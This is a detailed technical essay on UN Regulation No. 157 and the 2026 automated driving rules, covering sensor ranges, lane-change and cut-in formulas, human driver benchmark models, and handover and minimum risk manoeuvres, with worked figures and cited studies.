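At 130 km/h the car needs about 130 metres of its 150-metre detection range for braking, and it covers the remaining 20 in roughly half a second. The regulation defines detection range as the distance at which the system can reliably recognise a target and generate a control signal, so recognition should be complete before that half-second begins. The remaining delay is mostly the time the brakes take to build up force. The car may also brake harder in an emergency, and at 6 m/s² it would stop from 130 km/h in about 109 metres. On a dry road the figures look adequate, but they leave noticeably less margin above 60 km/h than at 60, and the regulation gives no reason for the difference.

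The required ranges are too short for a slippery road, where braking from 130 km/h at 3 m/s² takes about 217 metres. Because a car cannot achieve the range and the deceleration in all conditions, the regulation requires the system to reduce its maximum speed so that it can still stop behind a stationary vehicle. If fog cut the reliable range to 60 metres, for example, the table would imply a maximum of 80 km/h, or less on a wet surface.

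The technical service must verify the declared range on a track, using dummy pedestrians and motorcycles in the car's own lane and at the outer edges of the neighbouring lanes. The test doesn't include objects such as a lost exhaust pipe, which would be harder to detect at 150 metres than a pedestrian or motorcycle. The manufacturer must also provide evidence that wear and ageing won't reduce the sensors' performance below the required minimum during the system's lifetime.

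The manufacturer declares the rear sensing range, for which there is no such table, and the lane-change rules determine which lane changes that range allows. If the system detects no approaching vehicle in the lane it wants to enter, it must assume that one is travelling just beyond the reach of its sensors, at 30 km/h over the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. The car may make an ordinary lane change only if this assumed vehicle could avoid it by braking at no more than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 seconds after the car begins to cross the line. The gap must never fall below the distance the car itself travels in one second.

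If the speed limit is 130 km/h and the car is behind a truck at 80, it needs a gap of about 113 metres to a vehicle assumed to be approaching from behind at 160. With speeds in metres per second, the gap is the difference between the two vehicles' speeds times 0.4, plus the square of that difference divided by 6, plus the distance the car travels in one second. At 130 km/h the car would need only about 51 metres. A car with a short rearward sensing range can therefore change lanes only when it is moving at close to the speed of the traffic it joins. The rule doesn't need to set a minimum range, because it makes the car act on the worst case that its sensors can't exclude.

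### Obeying the traffic law of each country

Paragraph 5.1.2 requires the active system to comply with the traffic rules that concern the driving task in the country of operation. The paragraph required only this in the September 2021 version. The 01 series also requires the system to respond to emergency and enforcement vehicles, which covers the gap that France had pointed out.

One sentence in the paragraph brings in the traffic codes of dozens of countries, including any later changes to them. Other clauses set a UN number that applies only where national law has no more specific rule. The limit of 3 m/s² in the lane-change rule, for example, applies "in the absence of more specific traffic rules". For following distance, the regulation has its own table of time gaps up to 60 km/h, and above that speed the national minimum applies. If a country's law requires only a "sufficient" distance,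 the car has no number to follow above 60 km/h, where distance matters most. Another clause allows the car to leave its lane to make way for emergency vehicles where national rules or the "common practise" of other road users require it, so an engineer may have to program local custom as well as law.

The approval form includes a table of 56 countries, from Germany to Pakistan. It records the countries for which the manufacturer has declared that the system "had been assessed to comply with local traffic rules", with a column for restrictions. The form doesn't require the manufacturer to state who made the assessment or how.

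That omission matters because of mutual recognition. A German approval counts in Japan, but the German authority has no particular knowledge of Japanese traffic law and will probably carry out the road test in Germany. The test must cover speed limits, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the response to at least three other road signs. Checking that the car doesn't cross solid lines where they forbid a lane change is only recommended. The authority must measure the gaps to other vehicles and the car's position in its lane, but it may judge compliance with traffic rules "at least qualitatively". Some fifteen hours of driving can't cover a traffic code, so the regulation also requires the manufacturer's safety management system to cover compliance with traffic rules while the cars are in use.

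In a draft form for the EU's own approval rules, the European Commission (2021) asked for a more precise declaration, covering the "Member States and specific areas" where the manufacturer had assessed the system against local rules. A comment in the draft gives the example of a system restricted to roads with certain characteristics rather than a whole country.

The global version of the 2026 ADS rules has a similar duty to obey traffic law, but it refers to the "area of operation" instead of the country. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, invited comments on the draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, supported the global regulation as a whole and accepted obedience to traffic law as a design objective, but argued that the duty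 can't work as a federal standard. US law requires such standards to be objective and measurable, whereas state and city traffic rules often call for judgement. The Alliance also said that regulating a separate software version for every jurisdiction would be impracticable.

This is a strong objection to copying the clause into a US federal standard, but a weaker one to the duty itself. Human drivers have to adapt when they cross a state line, and a company that can't keep track of a city's rules can leave that city out of its ODD. The Alliance itself suggested that the safety management system should collect and integrate changes in traffic rules, which is close to what Regulation No. 157 already requires. The question remains open in Geneva too. A paper NHTSA submitted to the ADS drafting group in October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, includes "Adherence to Multi-Jurisdictional Laws"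 among its potential chapters.

### The ODD in the 2026 rules

Regulation No. 185 and its global counterpart, GTR No. 26, do not prescribe a road type. The manufacturer describes the operational design domain (ODD), which could be a motorway network, a city district or a single bus route. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN Regulation covers cars, vans, trucks, buses and some light four-wheeled vehicles. No single set of operating limits would suit all of these.

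Without that boundary, more depends on the manufacturer's description of the ODD. A paper listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* indicates that both texts have an annex on deriving "behavioural competencies" (roughly, driving skills) and test scenarios from the ODD. For example, if the ODD includes roundabouts, the system must be able to give way at them, and the manufacturer needs scenarios that show it can. The manufacturer then has to argue in the safety case that the system is safe within this ODD. If the manufacturer forgets to mention roundabouts, the skill and the scenarios may be missing too.

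How to describe an operational design domain (ODD) is still unsettled. In April 2026, WMG, an engineering research department at the University of Warwick, proposed two corrections to the draft guidance. One concerned a passage that treated traffic behaviour as part of the ODD. WMG pointed out in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) that the definition of an ODD doesn't include it. Under that definition, two cities with identical roads and weather could have the same ODD even if drivers in one merge far more aggressively.

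WMG's other correction, also on GlobalAutoRegs, was that dependencies within an ODD exist between the values of attributes as well as between the attributes themselves. Rain is an attribute, for example, and "heavy" is one of its values. A system might manage 100 km/h in light rain but only 60 km/h in heavy rain. A plain list of permitted speeds and permitted weather would not show this, and the car would have to monitor speed and rain together.

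The drafters know that the rules lack a common vocabulary for describing operating limits. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* records that their group listed "ODD description taxonomy" among the matters that the first versions don't address. Until manufacturers share a vocabulary, one could define heavy rain in millimetres per hour and another by visibility, and an authority would struggle to compare them.

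The guidance document covers ODD definition in detail, but WP.29 may not adopt it until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). If Regulation No. 185 enters into force in January as expected, the first applicants will have to describe their ODDs without adopted guidance. Some governments wanted to finish the document early, while others feared that a new timetable would jeopardise their national consultations.

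### Can anyone enforce a self-declared domain?

The Alliance doubts that regulators need to demand more detail. It notes that an international standard, ISO 34503, already covers how to specify an ODD, and argues that manufacturers have a strong incentive to be precise because they must do more testing if they define an ODD loosely.

That is true if somebody insists that the manufacturer test everything the description could cover, as an approval authority can. Under American self-certification nobody does so before sale, and a vague description then helps the manufacturer, which can argue after a crash that the conditions were outside the ODD. The Alliance's own concern is that the global regulation is unclear on how a manufacturer should manage changes to an ODD after certification.

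Consumer Reports (2026), an American non-profit that tests products, told NHTSA that without independent assessment, a safety case could become an unreviewed self-attestation. It also wanted objective criteria for judging whether a system drives as well as a competent and careful human. In its December 2024 survey of 2,130 US adults, 59% strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles and another 20% supported it somewhat. The detection-range test in Regulation No. 157 is a limited version of such a test. An authority could apply it to any car, whatever ODD the manufacturer declared.

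Consumer Reports also proposed that every incident report should state whether the system was operating outside its ODD, and that manufacturers should report the miles driven with the system active. The first proposal would help with a weakness in Regulation No. 157. If a car leaves its ODD "inadvertently" during the road test, the regulation requires authorities to evaluate that part of the drive. In everyday use, however, the required log records transition demands but not the weather. If a car fails to detect that it has driven into fog, it issues no demand and the log shows nothing unusual. An investigator would have to reconstruct the conditions from other evidence and compare them with the declared ODD, which is possible only if the manufacturer described it precisely enough for an outsider to apply.

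## Collision avoidance written as numbers

Paragraph 5.1.1 of Regulation No. 157 forbids the active system from causing any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It also requires the system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another. An engineer can't check a car against either requirement directly, because both depend on what would have happened if the car had behaved differently. The drafters therefore wrote specific requirements for the most common dangers on a motorway and used a comparison with a human driver for the rest.

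| Situation | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| Stationary vehicle or person, or a blocked lane | Stop in time, at any speed at which the system may currently drive |
| The vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can | Avoid a collision, unless that vehicle had just cut in too close |
| A slower vehicle cuts in | Avoid a collision if the time left exceeds a calculated threshold |
| A pedestrian crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h | Avoid a collision up to 60 km/h; above that, reduce the potential for one |
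| A vehicle comes the wrong way | React so as to mitigate the effects |
| Other conditions | Do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver |

In effect, the pedestrian rule requires a car travelling at 60 km/h to react before the pedestrian enters its lane. A person walking at 5 km/h takes about 1.3 seconds to get from the edge of a 3.5-metre lane to its middle, and the car covers 21 metres in that time. Braking at 6 m/s² takes 23 metres, even if the car starts braking immediately.

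### Following distance

The regulation's minimum time gap for cars and vans rises from 1.0 second at walking pace to 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, at 60 km/h. Trucks and buses need 2.4 seconds at that speed, or 40 metres.

If the vehicle ahead brakes at 7 m/s² and the automated car can manage only 6, the vehicle ahead needs about 20 metres to stop from 60 km/h and the automated car about 23. That difference uses up 3 metres of the gap between them. The 23 metres left of the gap give the automated car about 1.4 seconds to react, which should be ample for a computer.

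Above 60 km/h, national law sets the minimum following gap, but the car must still avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes at full force. At 130 km/h, with the same two decelerations, a one-second gap would leave only about 0.6 seconds to react. A manufacturer may therefore have to program a longer gap than national law requires.

Other drivers will often move into the gap. The car must then restore it at the next opportunity without braking harshly. It must also address "string instability", in which each vehicle in a line brakes a little harder than the one in front.

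### The cut-in formula

A car that closes on a slower vehicle doesn't have to stop to avoid it. It only has to lose the difference in speed, v_rel. At a constant deceleration a, the gap shrinks by v_rel²/(2a) while it does so. If the brakes take effect only after a delay t, the gap shrinks by a further v_rel × t. The smallest gap that avoids a collision is therefore

d = v_rel²/(2a) + v_rel × t

Engineers usually express such a gap as time to collision (TTC), the time until the vehicles would touch if both kept their course and speed. That is the gap divided by v_rel. With a deceleration of 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.35 seconds, the result is the threshold in paragraph 5.2.5.2:

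TTC > v_rel/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

If the time to collision (TTC) is above this threshold when the other vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid the collision. For a car travelling at 60 km/h and a vehicle that cuts in at 30 km/h, the speed difference is 8.33 m/s, so the threshold is 0.69 + 0.35 = 1.04 seconds. At that speed difference, this equals a gap of 8.7 metres, about a third of the normal following distance at 60 km/h.

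| Difference in speed (km/h) | TTC threshold (s) | Gap (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 1.04 | 8.7 |
| 50 | 1.51 | 20.9 |
| 70 | 1.97 | 38.3 |

The correct row depends only on the difference in speed between the two vehicles, so a truck that pulls out at 80 km/h in front of a car travelling at 130 km/h belongs in the row for 50 km/h.

A lane change takes several seconds and has no obvious beginning, so the rule also has to specify when the engineer measures the TTC. This is when the other vehicle's nearest front tyre reaches a line 0.3 metres beyond the lane marking. The vehicle's sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before then. If lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the other car is 1.9 metres wide and starts from the middle of its lane, it must move about 1.1 metres sideways to reach the line. The rule does not cover a car that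 moves this distance faster than about 1.5 m/s.

The regulation doesn't explain the figures of 0.35 and 0.72 seconds. Brakes need time to build up force, and at the regulation's assumed rate for human drivers, this would add as much distance as a delay of about 0.24 seconds. That would leave the computer roughly 0.1 seconds of the 0.35, so it probably has to recognise the manoeuvre during the 0.72 seconds before the tyre reaches the line. The formula also has no term for grip, although a car can't brake at 6 m/s² on snow.

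Another condition of the formula is that the vehicle cutting in keeps a constant speed, so the formula doesn't cover a driver who cuts in and then brakes. The rule on braking vehicles doesn't cover this driver either if the cut-in left less than the minimum following distance. The only specific standard left for this familiar and dangerous manoeuvre is the comparison with a human.

### When braking becomes an emergency

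The regulation treats a collision as imminent if braking below 5 m/s² can't prevent it. The system must then carry out an emergency manoeuvre, with full braking if necessary. In the example above, 4 m/s² would be enough if the brakes acted as soon as the tyre reached the line. After the 0.35-second delay, the car needs 6 m/s², so the situation becomes an emergency while the car is still reacting.

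The system may end the manoeuvre only when the danger has passed or the driver has switched the system off. It then continues to drive. If the car has stopped, it must turn on its hazard lights, but it may set off again by itself.

The car may also swerve, but it may cross a lane marking only if it has enough information about the traffic in front, beside and behind, and only if swerving is at least as safe as braking. It must not force a vehicle in the other lane to brake "unmanageably", a term for which the regulation gives no number. The system must also aim to avoid such a swerve if the danger was within its declared sensor range before it became imminent, because the car should have slowed down earlier.

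### Two simulated drivers

For conditions that the specific rules don't cover, paragraph 5.2.7 requires the system to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". Annex 3 provides two mathematical models of such a driver. Engineers simulate a traffic situation with the model controlling the vehicle. They class the situation as unpreventable if the simulated vehicle crashes and preventable if it doesn't. The annex covers cut-ins, sudden braking by the vehicle ahead, and cut-outs, in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a much slower or stationary one.

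Model 1 represents a driver with fixed reaction times. In a cut-in, the reaction time starts when the centre of the other vehicle is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, because vehicles normally wander by about that much. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Deceleration then rises to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) over 0.6 seconds. The driver brakes only if the time to collision (TTC) is below 2 seconds. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) point out in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* that the regulation gives no sources for these values. However, the Japanese carmakers' association JAMA has published some background to them.

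Model 2, the Fuzzy Safety Model, comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). It represents a driver who anticipates trouble and brakes in proportion to it. The model first checks whether the other vehicle, at its present sideways speed, would reach the car's path before the car passed. If so, it calculates two scores between 0 and 1.

The proactive score compares the gap with the distance the car would need if the other vehicle braked hard. It is 0 if comfortable braking at 4 m/s² would be enough, 1 if even 6 m/s² would not be, and between 0 and 1 otherwise. The critical score makes a similar comparison but assumes the other vehicle keeps its speed, so it rises above 0 only when a collision is close. While the critical score is 0, the model brakes at the proactive score times 4 m/s². As the critical score rises above 0, braking increases from 4 towards 6 m/s². The reaction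 delay is 0.75 seconds. The model is called "fuzzy" because it uses these graded scores instead of a single threshold between safe and unsafe.

When the car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other vehicle at 30 km/h, the proactive score rises from 0 at a gap of about 46 metres to 1 at about 33 metres. If the other vehicle is 40 metres ahead in the next lane and drifts towards the car's lane at 0.3 m/s, Model 2 would brake at nearly 2 m/s². Many careful drivers would probably do nothing yet, since the other vehicle may only be wandering.

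### One cut-in, three results

The formula and the two models can give different answers for the same event. An example is the earlier cut-in at 60 and 30 km/h, with a gap of 8.7 metres when the tyre reaches the reference line. This example assumes that the other car moves sideways at a steady 1 m/s from the middle of its lane, and that both cars are 1.9 metres wide in lanes of 3.5 metres.

| Standard | Clock starts | Braking starts | Result |
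|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | When the tyre reaches the line | 0.35 s after that | The car just avoids a collision at 6 m/s² |
| Model 1 | 0.7 s before | 0.4 s after | The model hits the other car at about 19 km/h |
| Model 2 | 1.1 s before | 0.35 s before | The model avoids a collision, and 4 m/s² would be enough |

Model 1's reaction time starts earlier than the formula's, but it is so long that braking begins with only 5.2 metres left, and the model needs 7 to avoid a collision. It would have avoided the collision if the gap at the line had been 10.5 metres. Under Model 1 this collision is unpreventable, but the formula requires the automated car to prevent it.

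The result depends on how quickly the other car changes lanes. At a sideways speed below roughly 0.75 m/s, Model 1 detects the movement long enough before the tyre reaches the line to avoid the collision. The formula's threshold is the same for slow and fast lane changes, provided the movement was visible for 0.72 seconds.

### The dispute over the criteria

The formula and the human comparison came from different groups. Japan's *Proposal for traffic disturbance test scenarios for ALKS* (2019) reached the working group on validation methods (VMAD) in November 2019, and JRC's *Comments on proposal for traffic disturbance test scenarios for ALKS* (2019) followed three weeks later. The formula was part of the main text, which the steering group ACSF was writing. The industry associations CLEPA and OICA responded to proposed deceleration thresholds in that group in January 2020, and Japan proposed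 thresholds for the cut-in test two days later, according to GlobalAutoRegs' list of papers.

The terms of the formula were still open when Germany and OICA brought their arguments about cut-ins to GRVA that February, according to UNECE's session report. Small changes to these terms matter to a manufacturer. In the 60 and 30 km/h case, assuming a deceleration of 5 m/s² instead of 6 would raise the threshold from 8.7 to 9.9 metres and excuse the car from avoiding cut-ins between those distances. Each additional tenth of a second of delay would add another 0.8 metres.

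Other delegates saw a problem with having two standards. After Japan presented the appendix on critical scenarios, Russia's expert asked for a clearer explanation of how it related to the main text. According to UNECE, the European Commission's expert said that the parameters in the appendix and in the formula's paragraph should be consistent. The draft appendix, IWG on VMAD's *Automated Lane Keeping systems (ALKS): Proposal for draft Appendix to Annex 4* (2020), had drawn comments from industry, and the group was still reviewing it during the session.

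At the March session, industry proposed further clarifications of the rules on cut-ins and pedestrians. In September, CLEPA and OICA again asked for clarification, this time of the phrase "anticipated TTC" in the cut-in paragraph, according to UNECE's list.

The current text answers Russia's question by using the human comparison only in conditions that the specific rules don't cover. It doesn't fully meet the Commission's request, because Annex 3 still presents its models as a way to determine when the car must avoid a collision in a cut-in, and Model 1 doesn't require the car to avoid a collision in some cut-ins where the formula does.

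### Tests on recorded traffic

In 2022 the JRC itself compared the driver models, using highD, a collection of vehicle movements filmed by drone over German motorways. Olleja and colleagues report that in many of the events Model 2 braked for vehicles that never crossed the lane marking. The JRC deserves some credit for this finding, since it had designed the model. But highD contains everyday driving, and the regulation needs a model of what a driver can do in a critical situation.

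De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), of the Dutch research organisation TNO, used the same dataset for a different purpose in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*. They asked how much the results depend on how engineers simplify a traffic scenario. Real drivers speed up, slow down and steer unevenly, but the regulation describes a cut-in with only a few parameters, such as constant forward and sideways speeds.

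The researchers selected 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs and 482 cases of hard braking from the recordings. None had led to a collision or near-collision, so they simulated each one ten times, with starting gaps from 2 seconds down to 0.2. They tested four simulated drivers: one that follows the cut-in formula, the two models from Annex 3, and one based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a published set of rules for safe distances. They used three measures of failure: a collision, a TTC below 1 second, and a "brake threat number" that shows how much of the available braking a driver would need.

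| Simulated driver | Collisions in 3,620 cut-ins | Cut-ins with TTC below 1 s | Collisions in 4,820 braking cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in formula | 349 | 2,249 | 2,202 |
| Model 1 | 538 | 457 | 1,303 |
| Model 2 | 387 | 205 | 15 |
| RSS | 266 | 157 | 6 |

In cut-ins, the formula driver collided less often than either human model, but the TTC fell below 1 second in 62% of its runs. It waits until the last moment and then brakes hard. An authority that counted only collisions would rank it above Model 2, and one that counted close calls would rank it far below. (Some collisions don't appear in the TTC column because the other vehicle hit the car from the side.)

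The collision counts don't estimate how often such drivers would crash in real traffic, because many of the starting gaps were artificially short. The formula was also never meant for a vehicle that brakes. De Gelder and Op den Camp gave Model 1 a 0.6-second delay after the TTC falls below 2 seconds, which differs from the regulation's timing.

Their main comparison is less sensitive to these choices, because it compares each recorded scenario with a simplified version of it, using the same simulated driver. For hard braking, many collisions that occurred when they replayed the recorded speeds did not occur in a simplified version with constant deceleration, like the regulation's. For cut-ins, including the other vehicle's acceleration improved the match between the two versions. Treating the lane change as instantaneous generally made the match much worse, because the simulated driver had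 less time to react.

These errors change what the regulation requires. If the simplification hides a collision, engineers will class the situation as preventable even though the model driver would have crashed in the original. If it creates a collision, they will not require the automated car to handle a situation that a careful driver could have handled. The choice of parameters can decide the result, so De Gelder and Op den Camp's recommendation seems modest. They propose an amendment that would require a justification for the chosen parameters, taking into account the system, the type of scenario and the measure of safety.

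Olleja and colleagues tested the models on 38 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers for two years. In each near-crash, another vehicle had cut in and the driver had braked just in time. The researchers reconstructed the movements from video and replaced the driver's braking with each model's response. With no response, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

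Model 1 crashed in three of those 24. It braked in 34 of the 38 events, and in 27 of these it braked later than the human had, with a median difference of half a second. The crashes happened when the other vehicle moved sideways quickly, which fits the calculation above. Humans respond faster when they see a car swerve across, while Model 1 always takes 1.15 seconds.

Model 2 had no crashes. It braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, and its median lead across all the events was 0.7 seconds. In five events it braked more than two seconds earlier, and in one it braked for a vehicle two lanes away. The humans often anticipated too, braking while the other vehicle was still entirely in its own lane in 63% of the events, compared with 35% for Model 1 and 71% for Model 2.

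The sample is small and not representative. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and the researchers left out events in which the driver was distracted or swerved. They analysed only near-crashes, which partly explains why the human drivers avoided every crash, although only three of the 685 events they started from were crashes. Model 1 reacted later than these drivers, whom the researchers think were average or worse. If they are right, a competent and careful driver should have reacted earlier than the people in the sample.

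### Is a careful human the right standard?

A car could avoid almost any collision by driving slowly enough, so the drafters had to limit what counts as "preventable" by deciding how much caution to expect. A competent and careful driver is a better benchmark than an average one, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Traffic law already expects drivers to be competent and careful, and a victim could reasonably ask why a machine should meet a lower standard. The 2026 rules keep this benchmark.

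The regulation's safety annex also uses the benchmark to define "unreasonable risk" as an overall level of risk higher than that of a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". A system could pass this test because it never gets tired, yet still crash in a few situations that a careful human would have handled. Under paragraph 5.2.7, those crashes would count against it, however good its overall record. This stricter approach is sensible for approval before sale, when there is no overall record to examine, but it is harder to justify if it keeps a system that would have saved lives off the road.

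The opposite worry is that a human standard is too lenient for machines. A computer can watch in all directions and react faster than a person. Annex 3 acknowledges this and states that automated cars are expected to prevent some collisions that its model drivers can't. Paragraph 5.1.1 also requires the system to avoid any collision that it safely can, with no reference to human ability. The human benchmark is therefore a minimum, and a manufacturer can't defend a crash simply by showing that a person would have crashed too.

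A model that is too careful causes a different problem. Olleja and colleagues describe a car that drifts slightly within its lane and a second or two later suddenly cuts in. Model 2 may already have slowed because of the drift, and so avoid the collision. Engineers would then class the collision as preventable, although a careful human might have ignored the drift and crashed. A system that copied the model would also brake for many harmless movements, which would annoy its passengers and could surprise the drivers behind.

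They suggest that better models should respond to urgency, for instance to how fast the other vehicle is moving sideways. They also point to a model from the robotaxi company Waymo, in which an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict reacts when other road users do something the driver didn't expect. This model looks promising, but a regulator would want independent tests of a benchmark made by a company it may have to judge.

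The weaknesses of the current models matter less than they would if manufacturers had to match the models to pass. Paragraph 5.2.7 says only that the models "may be taken as guidance", and the manufacturer must demonstrate the system's abilities in a separate safety assessment. The original text, as republished by Lexploria, was a little firmer because it required the demonstration to take guidance from the appendix. Annex 3 is less consistent, saying that engineers "should" use Model 1's values but "shall" use Model 2's. The most plausible reading is that Model 2 is optional, but anyone who uses it must keep its values.

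Treating the models as guidance lets an authority disregard a plainly wrong result, such as Model 1's slow response to a fast lane change. It also leaves open which model to use, and a manufacturer will prefer the one that classifies more collisions as unavoidable. The formula removes that choice for ordinary cut-ins, which authorities also check on a test track. No formula covers a driver who cuts in and then brakes, so the authority has to decide whether the manufacturer's simulated human was careful enough.

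## Handing back control and stopping safely

A driver who has stopped watching the road can't take over the instant the system reaches its limits. Regulation No. 157 therefore requires the car to warn the driver, keep driving while the driver gets ready, and stop by itself if the driver doesn't respond. The regulation divides this process into stages and specifies a time or a deceleration for most of them.

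### What triggers the warning

Several things trigger a transition demand, and they differ mainly in how much notice they give. A planned event is known in advance, such as the exit where the route leaves the motorway. The demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. An unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck, is not known in advance, so the demand must start as soon as the car detects the problem. A failure that prevents the system from meeting the regulation also triggers an immediate demand.

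Drivers can trigger a demand to take over by leaving the seat for more than a second, unbuckling the belt, pressing a pedal or switching on the indicator. The system may ignore pedal and indicator inputs slight enough to be accidental. The car must also issue a demand if its monitoring finds that the driver is no longer available. The demand also serves as an alarm for a sleeping driver, and the car stops if it doesn't wake them.

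### From the warning to standstill

| Stage | Timing | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Transition demand | From the trigger | Gives a visual signal plus sound or vibration, turns off films and games on its own screens, and keeps driving |
| Escalation | Within 4 s of the demand | Strengthens the warning, which must now include vibration or brief jerks if the car is moving |
| Minimum risk manoeuvre (MRM) | No earlier than 10 s after the demand | Turns on the hazard lights and slows down, aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s² |
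| Standstill | End of the MRM | Switches the system off, leaves the hazard lights on and does not move again without manual input |
| Reactivation | After the next engine start | Allows the driver to use the system again |

The car may slow down during the transition phase, but it must not stop unless the situation requires it, for example because traffic ahead has stopped, or unless a jerk of the brakes that began below 20 km/h brings it to a halt. Without this rule, a manufacturer could make the car begin stopping at every transition demand.

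The driver can end the demand by taking hold of the wheel, if the system confirms that the driver is attentive, or by deliberately overriding the system or switching it off. The car must then hand over the whole driving task. It must not switch automatically to a lane-keeping assistance mode, probably because a driver could easily misunderstand who was steering. It may gradually withdraw some corrective steering support, and emergency braking stays available.

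The regulation lets the MRM start after 10 seconds at the earliest and sets no latest time, so a manufacturer could wait 20 seconds if the road ahead allowed it. Press accounts often describe the 10 seconds as the driver's deadline instead. According to IOTA's *DfT concern over 10 second rule for all lane keeping systems*, for example, the car must slow down if the driver doesn't respond within that time.

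The ban on reactivating the system before the next engine start is the strictest part of the sequence. It presumably exists to stop a driver who slept through the alarm from waking up in a stationary car and immediately switching the system back on. Restarting the engine is easy, but someone has to be awake to do it.

### How far the car travels

If the car holds its speed for 10 seconds and then brakes at a steady 4 m/s², it covers these distances.

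| Speed (km/h) | Distance in 10 s (m) | Braking distance (m) | Total (m) | Time to standstill (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 167 | 35 | 201 | 14 |
| 80 | 222 | 62 | 284 | 16 |
| 100 | 278 | 96 | 374 | 17 |
| 130 | 361 | 163 | 524 | 19 |

At 130 km/h the total distance is about 524 metres, more than three times the minimum forward detection range of 150 metres. The car therefore can't rely on its sensors to detect a planned event in time, and will usually need a map. It can shorten the distance by slowing down while it waits for the driver. If it brakes gently from 130 to 80 km/h at 2 m/s² as soon as the demand starts, it needs only about 332 metres.

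An unplanned event can leave far less time. A car travelling at 130 km/h that detects a blocked lane at 150 metres would reach it in 4.2 seconds without braking, about when the warning has to escalate. To stop in time, it would have to brake immediately at 4.3 m/s² or more, which is harder than the MRM's target. The system therefore has to stop the car under the collision-avoidance rules while the demand is running, rather than wait for the driver or the MRM.

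### Severe failures

The regulation lets the car start the MRM immediately after a severe failure of either the ALKS or the vehicle. A severe ALKS failure, such as the loss of an electronic control unit, affects the safe operation of the system itself and should be very unlikely. A single failed sensor counts only if something else also makes operation unsafe. A severe vehicle failure, such as a loss of power, a brake failure or a sudden loss of tyre pressure, would also cause problems for a human driver.

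Starting the MRM at once cuts the stopping distance at 130 km/h from 524 metres to 163. It can be shorter still, because the car may brake harder than 4 m/s² after a severe failure. But the clause only allows an immediate MRM and does not require it, and the manufacturer declares which failures lead to one. That discretion is reasonable. After a burst tyre, for instance, rolling on gently while an alert driver takes the wheel could be safer than braking hard in the fast lane.

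The regulation also states that a system in this condition may no longer be able to meet the requirements, but must still aim to enable a safe handover. A car that has lost its main power supply can do that only with a backup, so the clause affects the hardware that manufacturers have to install.

### Where the car stops

The first version of the regulation had the car stop in its own lane because GRVA had postponed deciding on lane changes during an MRM. The UK government's 2020 call for evidence, *Safe use of Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS)*, included a section on "Coming to a stop in lane".

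Much of the work on a replacement came from Japan. GlobalAutoRegs lists five Japanese papers from June to December 2021 with MRMs in their titles, including a proposal to amend the paragraph on where the car stops. Japan's traffic safety laboratory, NTSEL, also filed a study of MRM lane changes in September. In November the industry associations CLEPA and OICA proposed how such a lane change should work with the hazard lights.

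Under the resulting 01 series, the car must stop in the place that offers "the greatest minimisation of risk achievable under the given circumstances", which include the traffic, the weather and any failure. Possible places are an emergency lane, the hard shoulder, the area beside the road, the slowest lane and the car's own lane. The car may therefore still legally stop in its own lane if it can't reach a better place. Systems that are limited to 60 km/h and can't change lanes normally stop this way.

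During an MRM, the car may change lanes only if this can be expected to minimise the risk, and normally not in the first three seconds. It may change lanes earlier if the hard shoulder is about to end, if a failure makes it necessary, or if the lane change would be no more critical than an ordinary one. During the three-second wait, the hazard lights give the drivers behind some warning. If the car brakes at 4 m/s² for those three seconds, it also slows from 130 to about 87 km/h, close to the speed of the trucks in the slow lane. The car must use its indicators instead of the hazard lights during the lane change, then turn the hazard lights back on.

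The rules on gaps are looser than for an ordinary lane change.

| | Ordinary lane change | Lane change during an MRM |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest braking the vehicle behind should need | 3.0 m/s² | 3.7 m/s² |
| When that vehicle can start to brake, at the earliest | 0.4 s after the car begins to cross the line | As the car begins to cross, if it has signalled for 3 s and drifted towards the line for 1 s |
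| Smallest gap, as travel time of the car | 1.0 s | 0.5 s towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder, otherwise 1.0 s |
| Wording | "shall not" | "shall aim not to" |

When a car travelling at 80 km/h moves towards a slower lane and has signalled long enough, the required gap to a vehicle approaching at 160 km/h falls from about 113 metres to 78. The drafters accepted a riskier lane change because stopping in a fast lane is usually worse.

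When moving onto the hard shoulder, the car must allow for an unseen vehicle behind, as in an ordinary lane change. But the assumed speed of a vehicle on the shoulder is only 80 km/h or 40 km/h more than the car's own speed, whichever is lower. If the shoulder is too narrow, the car may stop across the lane marking, partly in the traffic lane.

China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 goes further. According to UNECE, it requires level 3 systems to be able to change lanes when the user fails to take over. It will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

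### How long drivers need

In experiments, many drivers take back control in close to four seconds, the figure that delegates discussed in 2015. The difficulties are how much drivers vary and what happens after they take the wheel.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been monitoring the system and 6.1 seconds for drivers who had been reading a magazine. Individual times ranged from about 2 seconds to nearly 26, so a 10-second wait, though ample for the median driver, is too short for the slowest.

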